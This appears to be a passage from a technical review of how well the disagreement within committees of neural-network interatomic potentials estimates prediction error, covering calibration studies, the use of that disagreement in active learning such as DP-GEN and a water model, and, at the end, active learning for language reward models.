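In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) trained committees of eight neural networks for four systems. The networks in a committee normally had the same data and architecture and differed only in their random seeds.

The simplest system is a pair of atoms whose energy depends only on the distance between them. A known formula, the Lennard-Jones potential, supplied the correct energies, so this case needed no quantum-mechanical calculation. Each network trained on ten points at distances between about 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres. The committee's mean was very accurate within this range, but outside it the eight networks erred together. The direction of the error depended on the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit of a network applies to its input. At large distances,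 networks whose activation function levels off predicted energies that were too low, and most of those whose function keeps rising predicted energies that were too high.

Kahle and Zipoli then gave every unit a randomly chosen activation function. The predictions scattered much more at large distances, which is good evidence that the common architecture had caused part of the shared error. At short distances, all the networks still predicted too gentle a slope. The best uncertainty estimate came from a Bayesian neural network, for which they sampled 100 sets of weights compatible with the data. The spread of its predictions rose sharply on both sides of the training range and a little where training points were sparse. They did not try this method on the realistic systems because the sampling is so slow.

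The test systems were an aluminium surface, liquid water and a benzene molecule. Kahle and Zipoli trained the aluminium committee on simulations at 300 to 1,000 K and tested it on structures from simulations at up to 1,500 K. For water, they trained on the lowest-energy quarter of 1,200 configurations and tested on the rest. They did the same for benzene with the lowest-energy sixth of 1,500 configurations. The reference values for benzene came from CCSD(T), a quantum-chemical method that is more accurate than DFT but much slower.

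For each system, they plotted the error of every force component against its spread and looked for a straight line through the origin with most or all of the points below it. A user would have to multiply the spread by the slope of this line to get a safe limit on the error. They used two established neural-network potentials, DeePMD and NequIP.

| System | Design | Multiplier that covers 90% of points | Multiplier that covers all points |
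|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | DeePMD | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | DeePMD | 7.7 | none |
| Benzene | NequIP | 1.4 | 8.2 |

In aluminium, the error was typically about ten times the spread, so a spread of 10 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, a unit of force) went with an error of about 100 meV/Å. To be certain that no error exceeded 100 meV/Å, a user would have to distrust every prediction with a spread above 1.6 meV/Å, including a great many accurate ones. For water, no multiple of the spread gives an upper limit on every error, because some force components had a spread of zero and were still wrong.

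The benzene committee's spread roughly matched its error. But this committee differed from the others in both its design and the chemistry it modeled, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the better match. Kahle and Zipoli advise users to calibrate the spread separately for each system and architecture.

They also checked whether a large spread identifies predictions with large errors. In aluminium at 1,500 K it barely did, and they concluded that choosing new training structures at random would work about as well and take less computation. Selection by spread helped more for water, and there was some sign of a benefit for benzene. In all three systems, a spread threshold low enough to catch most large errors also caught many small ones, so even the fairly well-calibrated benzene committee was a mediocre guide to which predictions were wrong.

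### A committee trained on a liquid and tested on solids

The new structures in those tests were mostly hotter or more distorted versions of the training structures. In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) tested a larger change. They trained 30 NequIP networks on liquid silicon at 2,000 K and five densities, then tested them on eight crystal structures, a missing atom, an extra atom and a surface. Atoms in a liquid pass through many local arrangements, so it was reasonable to hope that the liquid data would cover most of those found in a solid.

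Within the liquid, the energy errors were small and roughly comparable with the spread, but even there the members made much the same mistakes. The errors of pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.85 on 1,000 held-out liquid configurations. The equal-variance formula from the previous section then gives a typical error of about 2.4 times the spread. Most configurations with spreads below 1 meV per atom had errors larger than their spread. Training the networks on different samples of the liquid data didn't make their errors more independent; the correlation was 0.88.

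For the solids, errors reached about five times the committee's spread. The committee wrongly predicted that hexagonal diamond, rather than ordinary cubic diamond, was the most stable crystal. In several crystals, the spread changed a lot with the volume while the error stayed large and almost constant. As the atoms around a missing atom settled into place, the spread changed by more than a factor of two, but the error remained near 1 eV.

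The committee's energy predictions had similar spreads, around 2 meV per atom, for two of the crystal structures, face-centred cubic and hexagonal close-packed. The committee predicted the energy of the face-centred cubic structure quite accurately and that of the hexagonal close-packed structure much less accurately, and it ranked the two in the wrong order of stability.

The spread therefore failed to measure the size of the error or to rank structures by error within a single crystal. It did rise with the error across broad groups, from the liquid to the crystals to the defects, so it could serve as a crude alarm. A threshold at the largest spread found in the liquid, about 2 meV per atom, would trigger retraining in every solid case that Lu and colleagues tested. They consider such a rule nearly useless because it would rule out using the potential outside its training conditions, even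 where it works well. That objection is fair when the aim is to decide whether to believe a result, but false alarms matter less when choosing where to run the next DFT calculation.

The spread grew with committee size up to about 30 members, where it was 2 to 2.5 times as large as with four. The formula from the previous section predicts a rise of only about 14%. A few outlying members, which a committee of four would usually not include, could explain the rest. Kahle and Zipoli found eight members sufficient for their systems, so the number needed seems to vary. Still, the usual committees of three to eight may understate even the disagreement that a larger committee would show.

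### Carbon under compression and tension

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, moving away from the training data in measured steps. They used 4,788 configurations of carbon as diamond, graphite, and single and double sheets of graphene, the one-atom-thick layer that makes up graphite. They trained on 90% of these and kept the rest for testing. Every network had three hidden layers of 128 units and a hyperbolic tangent activation function.

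Each of the four committees had 100 members. The bootstrap committee used resampled training data, the random-initialisation committee used different starting weights, and the other two used snapshots and dropout. The snapshots were saved every 100 passes through the data, after the training error had levelled off, and the dropout rate was 10%.

All four committees did moderately well on the held-out configurations. The average spread was similar to the average error, so the committees were roughly calibrated. They were worse at ranking individual predictions by error, and only the bootstrap committee had more than a weak correlation between spread and error. However, the bootstrap committee's spread underestimated its errors, particularly for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest this happened because many configurations came from the same simulations and closely resembled one another,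 so the resampled training sets differed too little. The snapshot committee performed almost exactly like the random-initialisation committee, but needed one training run instead of 100.

They conclude that the committee's spread is a reliable proxy for accuracy on data similar to the training data. Their results support this better for the spread's average size than for how it ranks individual predictions.

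For the harder test, they calculated how the energy per atom at zero temperature changes when the lattice parameter, the repeat distance of the crystal, is stretched or compressed by up to 10%. In graphene and graphite only the distances within the sheets changed. Diamond changed equally in all three dimensions, so a 10% compression reduced its volume by 27%. DFT calculations supplied the correct energies along each curve.

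For graphene and graphite near their normal spacing, the DFT energies lay within one standard deviation of the committee's mean. Under strong compression or tension, the predictions drifted away from DFT, and the spread often grew too slowly to indicate the error. For diamond, most of the DFT energies lay more than one standard deviation from the mean, whereas only about a third would if the errors were normally distributed and the spread were correct. When diamond was under tension, the DFT energy rose as expected, but the predicted energy flattened out.

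The networks' training set contained 759 diamond configurations. Kurniawan and colleagues projected the networks' numerical description of each atom's surroundings onto two directions, which together captured 98% of the variation in the training data. In this projection, the surroundings that occurred along the diamond curve barely overlapped with those in the training set. A calculation on a crystal can therefore be an extrapolation even if that crystal appears in the training data. The vibration frequencies followed the same pattern, with reasonable results for graphene and graphite and poor ones for diamond, where the spread was wide but the DFT values still fell outside it.

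As the lattice left the region covered by the training data, the spread in all four committees rose modestly at first, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. In graphene and graphite, this last stage appeared only with the range extended to 20%.

### Why the spread falls behind

The initial rise reflects the member-specific errors expected where the training data no longer constrain the networks to agree. The lag probably comes from errors the members share. No member was trained on the steep climb in energy that occurs when carbon atoms are pushed much closer together than in the training data. All members also use the same architecture and the same description of an atom's surroundings, so they are likely to miss the climb in similar ways, and the spread doesn't measure errors they have in common.

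For the last stage, when the spread stops growing, Kurniawan and colleagues considered the activation function. The hyperbolic tangent is almost a straight line for small inputs, but for large ones it approaches a limit of −1 or +1. An atom's predicted energy is a weighted sum of the outputs $h_j$ of the last hidden layer,

$$E=b+\sum_j w_j h_j,\qquad -1<h_j<1,$$

where the constant $b$ and the weights $w_j$ differ between members. If an extreme structure drives every $h_j$ to one of its limits, each member returns a nearly constant energy, however much further the crystal is compressed. The spread is then the spread of these constants. It can't follow the error upwards, and it falls if the constants happen to lie closer together than the predictions did on the way there.

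They checked this with the bootstrap committee for graphene. At a lattice parameter of 2.0 Å, far outside the training data, the outputs did indeed cluster at the two limits. At 2.3 Å, where the spread was high, they were more evenly distributed. But the outputs also clustered at the limits near the normal spacing, where the structures resemble the training data. Saturated outputs can therefore occur alongside good predictions, and can only partly explain the collapse of the spread.

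Kahle and Zipoli's experiment on a pair of atoms gives another reason for doubt, because networks with unbounded activation functions also erred together there, although the experiment did not show a falling spread. Kurniawan and colleagues did not repeat the carbon calculations with a different activation function, which would be the obvious next test. They also suggest that the members may have too little information far from the data to produce meaningful differences, but they leave the cause open.

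Increasing the dropout rate widened the spread in stretched diamond and brought it closer to the error, but in compressed diamond it changed neither the spread nor the error much. With 80% of the units switched off, the network could no longer learn the energy curve.

If the spread rises and then falls with distance from the training data, the same spread can occur at two distances, with a moderate error at one and a very large error at the other, and the spread alone is not enough to tell them apart. A simulation that drifts gradually out of the training region passes through the zone of high spread, so a program that stops when the spread first crosses a threshold could still catch it. A calculation that starts from a distant structure would skip that zone and give no such warning.

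### Accuracy, mixed training data and thresholds

Committees did better in a study of tungsten by Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*. They used the atomic cluster expansion, in which the energy is a weighted sum of fixed functions of each atom's surroundings. They trained on strained crystals, simulation snapshots and simple defects, and tested on complicated defects. Each committee had six members, and they measured disagreement by how far the most distant member was from the mean.

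Shuang and colleagues varied the accuracy of their potentials by using between 15 and 945 functions. As the typical force error fell from 172 to 51 meV/Å, the test structures' disagreements and errors became more strongly correlated, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of values. Disagreement over forces ranked errors better than disagreement over energies, and the largest force disagreement in a structure ranked them best.

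A likely reason for the improvement is that 15 functions cannot represent the true energy surface, whatever their weights. The members therefore make similar errors, and their predictions agree even where they are wrong. With 945 functions, the members share less of the error, and more of it depends on how each member was fitted.

Kahle and Zipoli suspected nearly the opposite, that more accurate networks are more overconfident, as other researchers had found outside atomistic simulation. Both claims can be true. Shuang and colleagues measured ranking, whereas overconfidence concerns calibration, so a more accurate committee could rank its errors better and also understate them more.

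The ranking was also better on the test structures than on the training structures. This fits the weak correlations that Kurniawan and colleagues found on familiar carbon data. When all the errors are small and similar, chance strongly affects their order, so a set with both easy and very hard structures is easier to rank.

Shuang and colleagues flagged configurations where disagreement exceeded a threshold, which they set at the upper quartile of the errors on the training data plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. With the most accurate model, the force-based threshold did not flag about 16% of the test configurations and the energy-based one did not flag about 33%, including some with large errors. The least accurate model flagged very few configurations even though its errors were high. The proportion flagged became stable only when the committee had at least ten members.

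The warning threshold failed almost completely when the training data were mixed. Shuang and colleagues trained on 30 slightly strained crystals and 30 tiny spheres of tungsten surrounded by vacuum, then tested on all the other kinds of structure. Disagreement still correlated strongly with the force errors, but the threshold flagged only 0.076% of the configurations. The training errors had two peaks, a low one for the crystals and a much higher one for the spheres. The spheres' errors dominated the threshold calculation, which made the threshold too high for everything else.

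They call this a complete failure because every test configuration was new by design. That is too strict a test of error detection, since the committee may still predict a new structure well, and one group of test errors was around 0.0001 eV/Å. More seriously, the alarm also missed structures from the group with errors around 0.1 eV/Å. Tokita and Behler's rule of thumb, which compares the spread with the typical error on known structures, has the same weakness, because errors on a difficult group of known structures raise the threshold for all the others.

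Shuang and colleagues prefer D-optimality, a method that needs only one potential. It selects a small set of extreme training examples and expresses each new atomic environment as a combination of them. If any coefficient exceeds 1 in magnitude, the environment counts as an extrapolation. This method flagged over 99% of the configurations in the tungsten test with more uniform training data, and 75.4% in the mixed test. In the mixed test, it was less closely related to the force error than committee disagreement was, and in the more uniform test, many of the atoms it flagged had small errors. Shuang and colleagues improved the method by dividing the training data into groups of similar structures and comparing each new environment with every group separately. They suggest that committees could also use a separate threshold for each group, but training many more models would take considerably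 more computation.

### Rescaling and conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a more careful version of the usual remedy for a spread that is too small, a constant multiplier fitted on held-out DFT calculations. For each of $n$ calibration structures, the user divides the size of the error by the spread. To get 90% intervals, they sort these ratios and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the multiplier $q$. With 99 structures, it is the 90th smallest ratio. The interval for a new structure is then

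$$\bar f(x)\pm q\,s(x).$$

If the new structure comes from the same source as the calibration structures, this interval contains the DFT value with at least 90% probability. The guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, even if the committee's spread is only weakly related to its error, although the intervals may then be too wide to be useful.

Kahle and Zipoli's 90% multipliers are essentially conformal multipliers without the small correction for sample size. With these multipliers, a spread of 10 meV/Å would become an interval of ±140 meV/Å for aluminium and ±14 meV/Å for benzene. Using one system's multiplier on the other would therefore make the interval wrong by a factor of ten.

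The guarantee holds on average over all new structures. Intervals could contain the DFT value for 99% of the easy structures and only half of the hard ones, and still reach 90% overall. Multiplying every spread by the same number also doesn't change their ranking. A prediction with zero spread, as some for water have, still gets an interval of zero width.

Calibrating the spread with a constant multiplier works only as long as the relation between spread and error holds. A multiplier fitted to liquid silicon would have been too small for most of the silicon crystals. No single multiplier could work for a crystal in which the spread changed but the error did not. In strongly compressed carbon, the rescaled intervals would have narrowed as the predictions got worse.

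Lu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier comparisons, including Kahle and Zipoli's, found a roughly linear relation between spread and error, which would make rescaling a sensible remedy. They attribute the difference from their own results to the earlier test structures, which lay much closer to the training data. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. Rescaling can correct a committee for moderately new structures if the calibration set contains similar ones, but a multiplier fitted to familiar structures is little help in estimating the error for a new phase or a defect.

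### Methods that need only one potential

The extra computation a committee needs is a particular problem for foundation potentials, which are very large models pretrained on chemically broad data. In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles*, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared committees with methods then available that needed less computation. According to Lu and colleagues, in this and similar comparisons on molecules, bulk materials and surfaces, the methods performed much alike. Committees were slightly more reliable, but all the methods tended to understate the error.

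In *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026) screened 16,250 networks for seven elements. Among other methods, they compared committees of the ten best networks with single networks that predict a variance along with each energy and force. They found that the better method depends on the amount of training data nearby. The single networks were competitive where data were plentiful. Where data were sparse, they tended to overstate the error while committees tended to understate it, which makes the single networks safer there for a user who wants to avoid undetected failures.

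Wimer and colleagues measured calibration by the root-mean-square difference between the stated uncertainty and the size of the actual error. This score also depends on accuracy. If errors are normally distributed and the stated standard deviation $\sigma$ is exactly right, the score is still about $0.64\,\sigma$ rather than zero. A more accurate model can therefore get a better score without being better calibrated.

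Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, propose judging only whether a prediction is reliable, instead of estimating the size of its error. Their method, PROBE, adds a small classifier to a finished potential without changing the potential. A neural-network potential computes a list of numbers for each atom before it predicts the energy. The classifier combines these lists for the whole molecule and returns the probability that the energy error is above a fixed limit. It learns from molecules whose true errors are known, and the limit is the median of those errors.

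PROBE was tested on AIMNet2, a molecular potential, with 3.76 million held-out molecules and a limit of 1.64 kcal/mol (about 71 meV for the whole molecule). The user can choose to accept only classifications with sufficiently high confidence.

| Minimum confidence | Molecules with a verdict | Correct verdicts | Mean error if judged reliable (kcal/mol) | Mean error if judged unreliable (kcal/mol) |
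|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 71.6% | 1.19 | 4.21 |
| 0.7 | 54.0% | 83.2% | 0.94 | 6.66 |
| 0.9 | 23.9% | 93.2% | 0.71 | 10.22 |
| 0.99 | 10.8% | 97.9% | 0.58 | 13.14 |

On the same molecules, the spread of a four-member AIMNet2 committee had a rank correlation of only 0.229 with the error. Mehdi and colleagues labelled the half of the molecules with the larger spread as unreliable, which was correct 57.6% of the time. Labelling every molecule as reliable would have been correct 60% of the time.

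The comparison with 60% understates the committee's performance. A random division into halves would be right only 50% of the time, and even a perfect ranking would be right at most 90% of the time, because half the molecules were labelled "unreliable" and only 40% were unreliable. The spread contained some information about error, but not much. The published figures imply that about 48% of the molecules with the larger spread were unreliable, compared with about 32% of the rest.

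PROBE also had the advantage of learning from known errors, whereas the committee's threshold was the median spread. Larger molecules tend to have larger total errors, and PROBE receives the number of atoms as an input. Mehdi and colleagues divided the committee's spread by the square root of that number but did not divide the error by it. This may account for part of the gap between the methods. PROBE's most confident classifications are still impressive, and its probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, differing by 0.039 on average. The study therefore tests both ranking and the calibration of the predicted probability that an error exceeds a limit.

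With the same settings, PROBE was right for 80.5% of 50,195 molecules on a second potential, MACE-OFF23, but Mehdi and colleagues did not compare it with a committee there. They tested only energies, so it is unknown how well PROBE works for forces, which drive a simulation. They expect it to do worse on chemical environments completely absent from the training data, and propose training it on molecules of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, then testing it on heavy halogens or transition metals. Until someone does this, there is no evidence that PROBE would still give warnings in the distant regions where the carbon committees' spread levelled off or fell.

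## Experiments that use disagreement to request new labels

A committee's spread can help researchers choose structures for DFT even when it greatly underestimates the error, because the choice requires only a rough ranking by error. Researchers train a potential on a small dataset, run simulations with it, compute DFT labels for some of the configurations where the committee members disagree, and train again on the enlarged set. Some programs pause a simulation for a DFT calculation as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold. Chepkasov and colleagues report that this method sometimes takes fewer than 100 reference calculations for simple elements and small molecules. Other programs finish the simulations, then select a batch from the saved configurations.

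### The loop in DP-GEN

*DP-GEN* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that selects batches of configurations to label and runs the whole six-step loop with little supervision. Its worked example is a copper potential intended to be equally accurate from absolute zero to twice the melting point, at pressures up to 50,000 bar.

1. Train four networks on the DFT data collected so far, with different random seeds and no other difference. The first data for copper came from slightly distorted crystals and very short DFT simulations at 50 K.
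2. Run hundreds or thousands of short simulations with the current potential, and save a configuration every 0.02 picoseconds.
3. Score each configuration by the force disagreement on its worst atom,
$$\epsilon=\max_i\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\lVert \mathbf F_i^{(m)}-\bar{\mathbf F}_i\rVert^2},$$
where $\mathbf F_i^{(m)}$ is the force that member $m$ predicts for atom $i$ and $\bar{\mathbf F}_i$ is the committee's mean.
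4. Accept the prediction if $\epsilon$ is below 50 meV/Å, discard the configuration if $\epsilon$ is 200 meV/Å or more, and keep everything in between as a candidate.
5. Draw at most 300 candidates at random for each crystal structure (100 for surfaces), run DFT on them, and drop any calculation that fails to converge.
6. Add the results to the training set and begin again, with longer simulations or at a higher temperature.

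The upper limit excludes the configurations on which the members disagree most. Zhang and colleagues reason that a configuration with such a large spread is probably unphysical, for example because two atoms almost overlap. A poor early potential can drive a simulation there, but a better one would not, so a DFT calculation would be wasted. A realistic structure that exceeds the limit at first can still become a candidate later, once retraining has reduced its spread.

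The share of candidates shows how quickly the members came to agree.

| Simulations | Candidates in first round | Candidates in second round |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals, 50 to 543 K | 8.29% | 0.00% |
| Crystals, 678 to 1,221 K | 5.45% | 0.00% |
| Crystals, 1,357 to 1,900 K | 2.96% | 0.00% |
| Crystals, 2,036 to 2,579 K | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Surfaces, 50 to 543 K | 53.97% | 0.16% |

Each rise in temperature up to the melting point produced new candidates. The first simulations of surfaces produced far more, because the training data had until then contained only bulk solid copper. About 130,000 configurations qualified in the first surface round. Labelling at most a few hundred of them reduced the share of configurations that qualified to 0.16%, and it never rose above 0.24% again. Over 48 rounds, the simulations produced 25 million configurations, of which 7,646 (0.03%) were labelled with DFT.

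*Deep Potentials for Materials Science* (2022), a review of this family of potentials, treats the loop as converged only when the simulations have explored all the relevant configurations. The user must decide which configurations are relevant and choose the starting structures and temperatures accordingly. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped after the crystals, the spread would have been tiny in every simulation they had run and would not have shown that surfaces still needed to be explored.

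### A water model from 814 calculations

Schran and colleagues used disagreement to build a potential for water that covers the liquid, two forms of ice and the boundary between water and air. They also wanted it to work in simulations that treat the nuclei as quantum particles. Hydrogen nuclei are so light that their positions are noticeably blurred, and a simulation can reproduce this by replacing each nucleus with many linked copies. Such simulations are extremely slow with DFT.

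They began with an existing 300-picosecond DFT simulation of liquid water at 300 K. They trained eight networks on 20 random configurations from it, leaving out a random tenth of the data for each network. In every round, the committee scored 5,000 random configurations from the same simulation, and the ten with the highest average force disagreement joined the training set. At first, disagreement was much higher on these ten than on the rest. The gap then closed and some structures came up for selection again, which suggested that the simulation contained little that was new. With about 100 added structures, the typical force error fell from about 60 to about 40 meV/Å. Averaging also reduced the error, from 48 meV/Å for a typical single member to 42 meV/Å for the full committee.

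This gave a training set of 111 structures. Over three further generations, the potential generated candidate structures under new conditions, and only the selected ones needed new DFT calculations. The second generation added about 250 structures from ice and from liquid at up to 400 K. The third and fourth added 240 and 205, including structures from the water surface, liquid under high pressure and a dense form of ice. The final training set had 814 structures.

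The first-generation potential was trained without surface data, so simulating a surface with it was risky. In a simulation of 216 molecules, the committee's energy disagreement occasionally became very large, and its force disagreement was highest for atoms at the surface. Schran and colleagues then applied their artificial energy term whenever the energy disagreement exceeded 0.33 meV per molecule. This removed most of the very large energy disagreements but hardly changed the disagreement over individual forces. They used a weak version of the term whenever they generated candidates and turned it off for the final tests.

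The bias serves much the same purpose as DP-GEN's upper limit, but it keeps the simulation from reaching implausible configurations instead of discarding them afterward. If the bias is too strong, it also keeps the simulation from reaching the structures that would add most to the training set. Because it acts only on disagreement, it does not keep the simulation out of regions where all eight members make the same mistake.

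On 8,000 new configurations, the final potential had typical force errors of 40 meV/Å with classical nuclei and 52 meV/Å with quantum nuclei. These configurations came from simulations run with the same potential, so the test could not include any that the potential wrongly avoids. Separate DFT simulations of the liquid at 300 K provide stronger evidence. The potential closely reproduced their interatomic distances and vibrations, with both classical and quantum nuclei.

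In the same comparisons, the potential trained on 111 structures did almost as well, although its force errors were about three times as large for quantum structures as for ordinary ones. The other 703 calculations therefore mattered mainly for conditions absent from the first simulation, such as the surface and the dense ice. Schran and colleagues attribute the potential's robustness to both the selection and the averaging. They did not train a committee on 814 randomly chosen structures, so they can't separate the two effects.

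### Recalibrating the spread in every round

DP-GEN's limits stay fixed while the committee changes. *AiiDA-TrainsPot* (Bidoggia, Manko and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the threshold in every round. The program fits a straight line to the committee's spread against its error on structures that already have DFT labels, then uses the slope to convert a tolerable error into a threshold for the spread. The default tolerable error for forces is 100 meV/Å, so if the spread is usually half the error, the threshold becomes 50 meV/Å. The program then picks up to 1,000 structures at random from those above the threshold, rather than those with the largest spreads, because the latter may be of no interest to the user.

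They tried it on carbon, starting from 48 structures that included crystals, nanoribbons (narrow strips of graphene) and fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms). The program first produced a set of 1,177 structures by stretching and distorting these, removing atoms and cutting surfaces. Ten rounds, with simulations at up to 5,000 K, enlarged the set to 9,537. The typical force error on held-out structures rose between the first and second rounds, then fell steadily to 293 meV/Å. Each round also adds structures to the test set, and the first simulations had produced many unlike the original ones, so the early rise doesn't mean that the potential got worse.

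Spread and error were roughly proportional at the end of this run. The calibrated threshold flagged nearly all the structures whose errors exceeded the tolerance, and most of the structures it flagged had such errors. Some of the correlation is built in, because Bidoggia and colleagues define the error as the root-mean-square error of the individual members, which by the ambiguity decomposition already contains the spread. The same identity implies that the spread cannot exceed the error, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the uncalibrated spread was too large for forces. The threshold's accuracy is also less impressive because the typical force error was almost three times the default tolerance. A large share of the structures probably exceeded the tolerance, so nearly any rule would have flagged many of them correctly.

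The adjustment also assumes that the ratio of error to spread is the same for new structures as for the labelled ones, most of which the committee has trained on. In the loop, DFT calculations on the selected structures soon test this. Bidoggia and colleagues also propose using the calibrated spread as an error estimate in finished simulations, where no DFT calculations follow to check it.

### Why a rough ranking is enough

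Schran and colleagues take the ten largest spreads, so their selection depends only on the ranking. A fixed threshold also depends on calibration, because the threshold determines when the loop runs out of candidates. In Kahle and Zipoli's tests on aluminium, the typical force error was about ten times the spread. If the same held for copper, DP-GEN's lower limit of 50 meV/Å would let through errors of roughly 500 meV/Å on the worst atom.

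Even a weak ranking helps somewhat. In Mehdi and colleagues' test, a thousand DFT calculations would reveal about 400 errors above the limit if the molecules were chosen at random, and about 480 if they were chosen from the half with the larger spread. That is a modest gain for training four networks instead of one, although choosing only the few per cent with the largest spread might do better.

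The loop also corrects some of its own mistakes. Each DFT calculation shows the committee's actual error on that structure, and training on the new label moves every member's prediction towards the correct value, even if the spread was a poor estimate of the error. If the selection misses a structure that the committee predicts badly, similar structures may appear in the next round, when the members could disagree more clearly.

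### Errors that never reach DFT

Using disagreement to request labels misses errors that all the members share, because the spread stays below the lower limit and the program requests no label. The next committee then has no new data on those cases and may repeat the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues' results for copper contain a likely example. After the loop finished, they computed the energy needed to create each of several defects and reported each value with the standard deviation among the four networks. The last column of the table shows the error divided by that standard deviation.

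| Defect | DFT (eV) | Potential (eV) | Spread (eV) | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing atom | 1.020 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Extra atom, octahedral site | 3.616 | 3.472 | 0.006 | 24 |
| Extra atom, tetrahedral site | 3.999 | 4.149 | 0.007 | 21 |

An octahedral site is a gap between six neighbouring atoms, and a tetrahedral site is a gap between four. The loop had not started any simulation from a crystal with an extra atom. The predicted energies differ from DFT by about 4%, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the agreement good. But the four networks agree with one another more than twenty times as closely as with DFT. The errors also have opposite signs, so the networks predict an energy difference of 0.68 eV between the two sites, instead of 0.38 eV.

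One remedy is to use part of the DFT budget to label configurations where the members agree. If a random sample of 300 showed no serious errors, a researcher could be 95% confident that the members are seriously wrong on fewer than about 1% of such configurations. A sample of this size would reveal a common shared error but could easily miss a rare one.

A simulation also has to reach a configuration before the committee can score it. Ordinary simulations spend nearly all their time near stable arrangements, so they rarely reach transition states, the high-energy arrangements that atoms pass through as the starting molecules react to form products. Researchers can push a simulation towards high disagreement to find more unusual structures, as a later section describes, but this doesn't help find errors that all the members share.

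### Selection with a pretrained network

In some recent tests, other ways of choosing structures to label worked better than committee disagreement. Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, adapted a potential pretrained on molecules to chemical reactions. Their main dataset, Transition1x, has DFT energies and forces for structures along reaction pathways. In each round they selected a batch from a fixed pool, revealed its labels, and trained the potential further.

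Their method looks for structures unlike those already labeled, without using disagreement. It describes each structure by a list of numbers taken from the pretrained network. In one version, these are the network's internal outputs, averaged over the atoms. In the other, they are the derivatives of the predicted energy with respect to 1,920 of the network's parameters. If two structures have similar derivatives, a training step that changes the prediction for one will change the prediction for the other in a similar way, so a label for one provides some of the information that a label for the other would.

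The similarity $k(x,x')$ of two structures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues then compute how much uncertainty about a new structure $x$ the labelled ones leave:

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf k,$$

where $\mathbf k$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the labelled structures, $K$ contains the similarities among the labelled structures, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single labelled structure and a negligible $\lambda$, this reduces to $1-k^2$. A similarity of 0.9 leaves an uncertainty of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 leaves 0.99. The formula contains no energies or forces, so it measures how well the labelled structures cover the neighbourhood of $x$, without estimating the error there directly.

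Both versions did better than committee disagreement, random selection and two standard ways of describing molecular structure. The version with derivatives worked best with a related rule that favours regions of the pool with many candidates but few labels. On average it reached the same root-mean-square error in 38% fewer rounds for energies and 28% fewer for forces, but it needed only 8% fewer rounds to reach the same mean absolute force error. Root-mean-square error gives more weight to large errors, so the method seems to have helped mainly with the worst predictions. *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) develops kernels of this type that also account for forces.

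Part of the advantage may come from avoiding duplicates. A committee scores each structure separately, so if it disagrees widely on ten nearly identical structures, all ten may enter the same batch. With the similarity method, selecting one of them lowers the uncertainty of the other nine. But the same method did worse when it used standard descriptions of molecular structure, so the pretrained network must also have contributed to the advantage.

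The committee was also a weak baseline. It had only three members, which all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of their training examples. Training each member on a different resample of the data made the results worse. Committees trained from scratch with different seeds performed about as poorly, so the shared starting point does not fully explain the poor results.

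### Biased training sets and missing baselines

Actively selected structures are not a random sample of those that a simulation will encounter. Chepkasov and colleagues warn that selecting for uncertainty alone can make a potential less accurate in its intended use. A training set full of rare, strained structures may improve predictions for those structures but worsen them for the ordinary ones that make up most of a simulation. If the test structures come from the same selection, as they do in AiiDA-TrainsPot, the reported error may also be higher or lower than the error in a real simulation.

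The review finds large savings in reference calculations, often by a factor of ten for potentials built for a single material, but notes that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random or diverse sample. Zhang and colleagues compared their copper potential with an older, hand-built force field, and Schran and colleagues compared theirs with DFT simulations and earlier water potentials. These comparisons show that the finished potentials are good. To measure what disagreement contributed, researchers would have to keep the simulations and the number of DFT calculations the same but choose structures at random.

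The candidate shares for copper suggest when selecting by disagreement would be better than selecting at random. In the first surface round, more than half of all configurations were candidates, so a random draw would have done nearly as well. Later, when about 0.05% were candidates, 300 random configurations would have contained fewer than one on average. Disagreement should therefore be most useful for finding rare configurations after the common ones have labels. Even this depends on the spread having some relation to the error, and Kahle and Zipoli found that random selection would have worked about as well for hot aluminium.

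### Choosing comparisons for people to judge

The loop has a less convincing record for reward models. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among three predictors to choose pairs of video clips for people to compare. According to Gleave and Irving's count in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), this reduced the number of labels needed in around three quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving tested the same idea on language, where labels are slow to collect. They estimate that one person would need more than four years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each.

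The experiment used 92,858 existing human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with the labels hidden at first. Every reward model started from the same pretrained network of 417 million parameters, with a new random output layer and a different resample of the data, and training could change all of its weights. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. The variance rule chose the comparison on which the reward models' predicted preferences differed most. Using preferences instead of raw rewards avoids the problem of unequal offsets between reward models.

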